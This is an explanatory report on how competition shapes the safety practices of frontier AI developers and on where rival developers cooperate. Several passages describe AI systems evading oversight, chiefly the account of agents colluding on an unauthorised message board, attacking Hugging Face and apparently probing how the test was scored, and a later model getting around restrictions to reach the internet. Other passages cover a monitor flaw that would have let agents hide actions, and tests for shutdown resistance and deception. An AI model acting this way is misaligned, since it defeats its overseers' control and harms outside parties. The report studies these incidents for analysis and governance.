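Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, explained how this would work at ASL-3, a level of security meant to stop criminals, but not governments, from stealing a dangerous model. Anthropic would check each new model's capabilities during training. If the model was capable enough to need ASL-3 security and Anthropic didn't have that security yet, it would stop training until it did.

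Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and has no such rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

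In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, it will delay its own until it can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither situation looks likely. Anthropic's lead is rarely more than a few months, and one company near the frontier with weak safeguards would void the second promise.

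Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The highest levels of security might be impossible for one company to reach, since the research organisation RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

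Anthropic also blamed competition. It wrote in the new policy that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

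The best evidence that competition mattered is Anthropic's new policy, which says the company would still delay a dangerous model if it had a clear lead. By its own account, its decision depends on whether it has close rivals. But a company might rather blame its rivals than admit that a pause would cost too much. The problem RAND described would also exist if Anthropic had no competitors, because a company that had promised not to continue without security it couldn't achieve would still have to stop indefinitely or change its promise.

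The timing fits either explanation. As far as outsiders know, the old rule never forced Anthropic to pause. The company introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost, and changed the rule before reaching the levels where keeping it might have been very expensive. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful companies overtook it, "has not yet arisen".

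Anthropic had been loosening its promise to pause for some time before dropping it in 2026, and had already made it conditional on competitors' behaviour. In 2023 the company allowed itself to relax the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. By 2025 it had added a footnote saying that it might lower its safeguards if any frontier developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. In that case it would admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act.

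Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, about a week before it announced that it had met the ASL-3 standard. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees skilled enough to steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from the large number of people using the model. This may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet. No public evidence connects the change to a competitor.

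A Wall Street Journal report blamed the 2026 change on competitive pressure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls that explanation oversimplified but not wrong, and says many outsiders who follow the company closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause.

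Anthropic did add some new promises. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases outside experts must review it. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public's interest, request these reviews and approve the reviewers. That month Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Every company has that freedom, though, and the old policy was valuable because it limited that freedom.

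### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed and determine that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

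Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause about competitors. They also complained that OpenAI had made it optional to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI said it would handle that danger through its terms of use and by watching for misuse. The clause is an explicit response to competition, but there is no similar evidence that competition led to the change in disinformation testing.

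The clause was probably still in force in autumn 2026. In May OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and in September it used the framework to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was safe to release. But by August it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause, so the clause is evidence only of what OpenAI might do under pressure.

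A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if a competitor's model will help anyone build a weapon, criminals can use that model, and OpenAI protects few people by refusing. But this argument doesn't work for the danger that developers lose control of their models, because a second model that might escape adds to the danger even if a competitor has already released the first.

The companies' policies could also weaken one another. Suppose xAI released a dangerous model with poor safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements somewhat, as long as it stayed more careful than xAI. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards only if all of those safeguards are strong, so it would not have to delay. xAI's release would have made both companies less careful, even though both were still following their published policies.

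### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The sources blamed competitive pressure. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

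A year earlier, the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May 2024 launch date. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This explanation has some merit. The Decoder reported that the company was planning automated tests because it increasingly updated models without fully retraining them, and a model that has barely changed may need only a short test. But this doesn't explain o3 well, because o3 was much more capable than the model before it. Since several insiders independently blamed competition, it probably did shorten these tests. It is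 harder to know whether this made anyone less safe, because neither model is known to have caused a disaster that a longer test would have prevented.

Some companies have also released models before publishing the results of their safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card, a document describing the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google said the early release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card because it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July without a model card and published one six weeks later.

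Competition may explain some of this. Three weeks is a large part of a lead that lasts only two or three months, so a company gains something by launching first and writing up the tests afterwards. But none of the three companies blamed a rival for being late, and a company that has finished its tests can usually describe them without delaying the launch. Carelessness or a wish to avoid criticism could explain these cases just as easily.

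OpenAI has since asked for much stricter documentation. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error). At the time, its own most capable models were paused after an accident.

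### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and it did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused on 26 February, two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

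On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hours later, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI said its agreement protected the same principles. The agreement let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but it cited existing laws on surveillance and weapons, and OpenAI kept control of its technical safeguards. Altman also said the government should offer every company the same terms and not punish Anthropic. He later admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit limits on surveillance a few days after signing.

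Anthropic did not believe existing law was enough, because the government can legally buy a great deal of information about Americans, which AI could then combine. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called much of OpenAI's approach "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone.

Anthropic kept its conditions, but competition made them less effective. The department could punish one supplier because it had another ready to sign the same day. If Anthropic had been the only company with a good enough model, the government would have had to negotiate, do without the model or try to force the company to comply. There is less evidence that OpenAI lowered its standards to win the contract. The two companies disagree about how well the contract's terms work, and only parts of it are public.

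The refusal was risky for Anthropic. The $200 million contract was small, equal to about 1% of the company's sales in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic told a court in March that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in sales that year. Customers partly made up for this. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and Anthropic's total sales grew enormously over the following months. The public seems to have rewarded a company for keeping a promise here, though the limits concerned surveillance and weapons, which people find easier to understand than most safety tests.

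### Anthropic holds back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not sell it to the general public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals had a similar tool. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The danger was therefore at least partly real, although the announcement was also very good publicity.

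On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that was available to everyone. It passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, and nobody outside the company knows how much those sales would have brought in. The loss was probably small. Anthropic was short of compute that spring, so it would probably have had trouble serving a large new model to everybody. Its sales in the third quarter were larger than in the whole first half of the year.

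This makes the Mythos restriction a weaker example of sacrifice than it first appears. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious. The shortage of compute may have been one of those circumstances. Still, a company mainly worried about being overtaken could have sold Mythos to its highest-paying customers, whereas Anthropic chose customers largely by how important their software was.

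### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's pauses followed an accident in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI stopped the research runs in which its best models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development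 because of safety concerns.

The Preparedness Framework gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Forlini writes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". So this may be the clearest example of a company keeping an expensive written promise, but OpenAI had also just suffered a public failure, and it is hard to tell how much the promise would have mattered without it.

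The restart was quick. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and said that the large run had resumed on 28 August. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, at first for a limited set of organisations. This was less than four weeks after OpenAI had first warned about the model. OpenAI had made real improvements in that time. For example, in a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did, although OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

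On 20 September another research model got around OpenAI's restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and barred its staff from running them with tools. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The September accident also tested a promise that OpenAI had made a month earlier. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that staff were expected to stop an activity if they could not rule out a serious alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 20 September they stopped it two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Nothing suggests that they waited because of a rival. A company that wants to keep a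 safety promise can still break it because its equipment or procedures fail.

Outside reviewers found other weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

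OpenAI says the August work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not said how much money it lost. Experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The new monitoring is a continuing expense that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

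The effect on OpenAI's position was probably small too. At the usual rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks would add about half a point and 11 days about 0.4, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. This is a rough guide, since OpenAI paused only some of its work and some projects stayed on hold for longer. But by 17 November its GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Anthropic's best model. OpenAI had also held back an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

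OpenAI took these steps without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it had to decide on the pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. In August Anthropic did not join the pause, saying that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

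So a company can hold back on its own, at least for a few weeks. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might worry more about another attack like the one on Hugging Face than about a two-week delay. We can't tell from these pauses whether a company would stop for six months and let a competitor take the lead.

### How outside reviewers rate the companies

Two organisations compared the developers' safety practices in 2025. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of independent experts to grade each company on more than 30 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The indicators cover areas such as testing, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. The scores follow the American school scale, in which an A is worth 4 points. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored how well each company identifies and manages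 risk, as a percentage of what SaferAI considers good practice.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | 35% |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | 20% |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | 18% |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | 22% |

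All of these scores are low. In both of the institute's 2025 editions, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. But four of the five scores rose a little between July and December, while the companies were competing hard, which suggests that competition does not always make developers less careful.

The companies also score very differently, although they compete for the same customers and staff. Anthropic's score was more than double xAI's in both editions, so companies still have some choice about how careful to be. The difference may partly reflect each company's position. xAI was trying to catch up, and a company that is behind may take more risks, as in the race experiments. But Meta was also behind, and it rose in the institute's ranking in summer 2026 while xAI fell.

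Reviewers mostly see what companies choose to publish, which is a serious weakness in the ratings. A company can raise its score by writing a better framework even if its staff still have only a week to test the next model. The two organisations also disagree about Google DeepMind, which is clearly ahead of Meta in the institute's index and slightly behind it in SaferAI's. Both rated the companies before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the scores do not reflect that decision.

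### What would the companies have done without rivals?

The most obvious comparison is between the years before and after ChatGPT. In 2019 OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and it later tested GPT-4 for six months. By 2025 it gave some testers less than a week. Competition seems a likely cause, but other changes in those years could also explain the shorter testing. OpenAI gained hundreds of millions of users, lost many of its safety researchers, released models more often and automated much of its testing. A company with no rivals might also have started to hurry once it had investors to repay and data centres to pay for.

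The public record is incomplete and could make companies look either more or less careful than they are. Companies announce their pauses, which make them look responsible, but not the tests they drop. Insiders revealed OpenAI's short testing times, and similar cuts at other companies may never have come to light. A company may also delay a model for safety reasons without saying so, to avoid alarming customers or revealing to competitors that it is behind.

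Competition also affects how much risk there is to manage. Without rivals, OpenAI might not have built a model as capable as Astra by 2026, in which case it would have had no reason to pause its training. Rivals may also have made OpenAI more careful after the attack on Hugging Face, because worried customers and researchers could have gone to Anthropic. A monopolist might have built dangerous models later but been less careful with them.

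Anthropic's new policy could eventually provide a better test. The company has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot show that the risk is contained. If it gets such a lead and waits, that would be good evidence that competition is what stops it from waiting now. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is clear enough, and a company that wants to keep going can usually point to a competitor that might soon catch up.

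## On what do rival developers already cooperate?

Although they compete as hard as they can, rival developers already warn one another about hackers and publish research together, and they have tested each other's products. None of this limits how fast any of them develops AI. So far the companies have cooperated mostly where they have little to lose. Warning a rival about a criminal gives away almost nothing, while showing it an unreleased model could lose a company its lead.

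### Warnings about outside threats

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its director, Chris Meserole, listed these six members for a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. Of the five leading American developers, only Musk's company was missing, and none of the members were Chinese.

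In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell one another about three kinds of danger, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. These are flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or tamper with a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or to act on its own. Sharing is voluntary, but the members' experts and lawyers needed about a year to agree on what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

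A company gives up very little by telling rivals about a jailbreak. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so the warning helps rivals fix theirs without helping them build more capable ones. The sender benefits too, because a disaster involving any company's chatbot would probably lead regulators to crack down on the whole industry.

Capabilities of concern are more sensitive, because a company that tells its rivals its next model can break into well-protected networks also tells them how good the model is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared all three kinds of information. However, the examples it gave were vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, so it is hard to know how much members reveal about new capabilities. The full agreement isn't public, and a commenter on an online forum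 pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that outsiders therefore can't check whether or how anyone enforces it.

The Forum also publishes short papers on safety practices. Those from early 2025 covered the thresholds in safety frameworks and how to report tests of biological risk. In May 2026 it published one on incidents, arguing that developers need clearer protections before they will share more (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The Forum has also used what members shared to write guidance on prompts that could have an innocent or harmful purpose, for example in biology.

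By June 2026 it had put more than $10 million into research on AI security and testing, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Anthropic alone took in about that much every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Companies can also warn the public together. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Signing required no sacrifice, and several of the signatories sell security products.

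### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions, so that it learns to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor does it with their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

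In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Forum. Pooling this information makes sense because each company sees only its own traffic. A distiller that Anthropic blocks can move on to ChatGPT, and one that spreads its questions over three companies will look more like an ordinary customer to each of them.

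The companies do this for both security and commercial reasons. Meserole told Congress that a student model acquires its teacher's capabilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the student if its developer releases it openly. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* emphasised the commercial reason, which is that distillation lets competitors build similar models for much less and undercut the original on price.

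The safety and revenue reasons are both real, and they call for the same action, so the arrangement doesn't show which matters more. But a capable open model with weak safeguards is equally dangerous however its developer trained it. The companies chose to work together against models that also copy their products, which suggests that revenue was a large part of the motive. However, they can act against copying, whereas they can't stop Moonshot from training a model by itself.

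This kind of sharing protects the companies' lead over others, which sharing a jailbreak report does not. If it works, it could make the American developers a little less worried about the Chinese ones, but it does not affect the two- or three-month gap between the American developers themselves.

### Joint safety research

Reasoning models work step by step in ordinary words, which a human or another AI can read for signs that the model is planning to cheat. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which warned that developers could easily lose this advantage. A developer might train a model to produce reasoning that looks good, and so teach it to hide its bad intentions, or might build a model that thinks in strings of numbers nobody can read. The paper recommended that developers measure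 how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The recommendations bound no one, so the companies risked little by letting their researchers sign, but following them could put a company at a disadvantage. For example, a newer technique called recurrent depth lets a model process a question repeatedly before it produces any answer. It can make models more capable but also harder to monitor, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. If the technique turns out to be very useful, a company that avoids it to keep its models easier to monitor may fall behind one that uses it.

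Researchers can also publish work that proves more commercially valuable than they expected. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, which included Dario Amodei, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They were interested in it largely for safety, as a way to get AI to do what people want when nobody can write the goal down exactly. A later version of the method helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT, and a company that had foreseen this might have kept the method to itself.

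### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results on 27 August. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the companies wanted to find problems their own tests might have missed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

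Each company used tests it had developed for its own models. Anthropic looked at whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, help with crimes or resist being shut down. OpenAI looked at how well Claude resisted jailbreaks, whether it deceived people and how often it made things up.

Anthropic and OpenAI have run security tests on each other's models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found that o3 behaved better overall than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. The finding about o3 is fairly credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish it. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered many more but also got more wrong. Which behaviour is better depends on the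 user. A lawyer, for example, may prefer a refusal to an invented court case.

OpenAI and Anthropic risked some embarrassment, but neither gave up much competitive advantage. Any paying customer could already use these models, though the companies relaxed a few safeguards for the tests. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 almost three weeks before the results came out, so Anthropic's criticisms applied to models that OpenAI was already replacing.

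That same summer, Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, but said it would still allow safety tests.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a second round of tests of the other's models. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had discussed one, this time under a legally binding contract. Accounts based on that report disagree about the outcome. Mint described the negotiations as ongoing, whereas Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had failed at the contract stage. 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, placed the discussions "earlier this year", which fits better with a deal that had stalled.

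The proposed terms would have protected each company by letting its rival test only models already on sale and making the rival promise not to keep its data. That promise would also have guarded against distillation, because a developer can use thousands of saved answers from a rival's model to train its own model to imitate the rival's.

### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had already told the US government. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

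Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) noted that joint statements by the two companies are rare. They shared credit for the cryptography findings, though three months earlier they had been arguing over credit for work on the equations of fluid flow. Publishing details of an encryption weakness could help criminals everywhere, including against the company that published them, whereas rushing to publish a proof about fluids does no harm. The companies also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

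The version OpenAI published doesn't name the affected algorithms, and the companies wrote that they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Keeping the methods secret protects the public. The dates would be less useful to an attacker, but they would show which company made its discoveries first and roughly how good its unreleased models were at the time. It is unclear whether the two companies have told each other how their attacks work.

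The statement is an example of cooperation on disclosure, but the companies did not promise to do less of this research. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend it. The companies argued that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway, and they appear to be continuing. They promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards won't slow the development of the next model, though they might inconvenience a few legitimate cryptographers.

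### What the companies keep to themselves

The companies don't routinely share their training methods, unreleased models or launch plans with one another. What they share depends more on whether it would help a rival catch up than on whether it concerns safety or business. They share information about distillation, which is largely a business problem, but they seem to say much less to each other about the dangerous abilities of unreleased models, which are a safety problem.

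Suppose OpenAI is two months ahead of Google. Reporting a jailbreak would not shrink that lead, but explaining a training method that would have taken Google six weeks to work out would erase most of it. With leads this short, even a fairly small technical secret can be worth more than the goodwill a company would gain by sharing it.

Warnings are also easy to check. Google can try a jailbreak on Gemini within minutes of hearing about it, and if a company sent only useless warnings, the others would soon notice. This exchange can work between companies whose leaders can't stand each other, which may be why it has grown even as the feud between Altman and Amodei has worsened.

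The commenter who wrote about the Forum's secret agreement thought that a company's lawyers and press officers might let it share worrying safety research with other developers but not the public, because that would carry less risk of bad publicity. Private sharing could therefore spread findings that would otherwise stay inside one company. It would help less with commercially valuable findings, because a company wants to hide those from other developers.

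In Gan's model, developers would slow down if they all published their capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. In reality, they keep many of those findings private. Their cooperation can make AI somewhat safer at any given speed of development, but it doesn't reduce their incentive to hurry.

### A standards body for the industry

Two proposals from 2026 would require more cooperation. In July Hassabis called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, supervised by a government agency, that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the business. His version could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation with federal oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Discuss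 Joint AI Safety Standards* (2026). He thought the industry should pay most of the cost, because testing requires expensive experts and a lot of compute. Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) explains that the body could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, confirmed that the three companies had been talking about safety for several weeks. According to Asianet Newsable, the talks appeared to concern safety measures, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Lehane said the talks did not need an antitrust waiver.

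Lehane compared the talks with aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The comparison is partly right, because a crash frightens passengers away from every airline, much as an AI disaster would hurt every developer. But an airline can explain an engine failure without helping its rivals win passengers, whereas explaining why a model misbehaved may require a developer to reveal how it trained the model. Governments also investigate plane crashes whether or not the airlines want to cooperate.

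By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up a standards body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They had first wanted federal involvement, but a draft White House order stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

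The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, certify auditors and spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some members thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources for the job. The companies had also not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. They had made the most progress on the parts that would least affect their competitive positions, such as a common form for accident reports. An authority that could delay a launch would reduce a company's lead.

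The planners didn't expect Meta or most open-weight developers to be among the first companies the standards body assessed, though it could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should make sure its own products are safe, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Both men have an interest in keeping their rivals from writing the rules, but the worry is reasonable, since three large companies may write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

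Somebody who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that the new authority would solve much, and thought that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation. Meserole had urged Congress in June to strengthen the existing channels instead of creating new ones, though he heads one of them and so has an interest in that view. Six companies, including SpaceXAI's parent, also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards when they signed a White House accord on 29 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

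### Musk's plan for rivals to review one another

Musk wants each developer to give its rivals access to new models before release so that they can look for security risks. He described the idea to The Economist in July 2026 and shared the interview again in September, when he backed Amodei's essay.

Rival developers would be very good at finding flaws in each other's models. They have the researchers and the computing power, they know how such models tend to fail, and they are motivated to find problems in a competitor's product. A government office or a small nonprofit may have none of these advantages.

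But a developer would be giving up what it now protects most. Its rivals would learn how capable the model was and roughly when it would launch, and they could save its answers to train their own models. A reviewer would also have a reason to exaggerate a flaw if that might delay the launch, or to overlook one if it expected the same favour in return. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that, in their model of the race, teams often cut more corners on safety when they know exactly how close their rivals are.

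The companies' behaviour suggests they would find this hard to accept. The testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed left out unreleased models. In September, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck didn't know how to give even one Anthropic employee access to an unreleased model for a mathematics problem. Independent evaluators working inside the companies, as Amodei proposed, could do much of the same testing without passing secrets to a competitor.

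Musk would also have had less to lose than some of the others. His models trail the leaders', so he would probably have seen better models than he showed.

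## When would rivals slow down of their own accord?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would call for a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. It is one of two papers by the same two economists on when competing companies would stop or slow down. An executive risks little by promising to pause if everyone else does. But even companies that care only about profit might slow down without a government forcing them to, if a disaster would ruin them all.

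### Two companies and a safety threshold

The second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), models two companies that choose only how fast to advance, whereas companies in the earlier models of the race cut safety to win. Each company picks a speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and society's readiness, rises at a fixed rate between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company rises above it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, however far behind the other one is.

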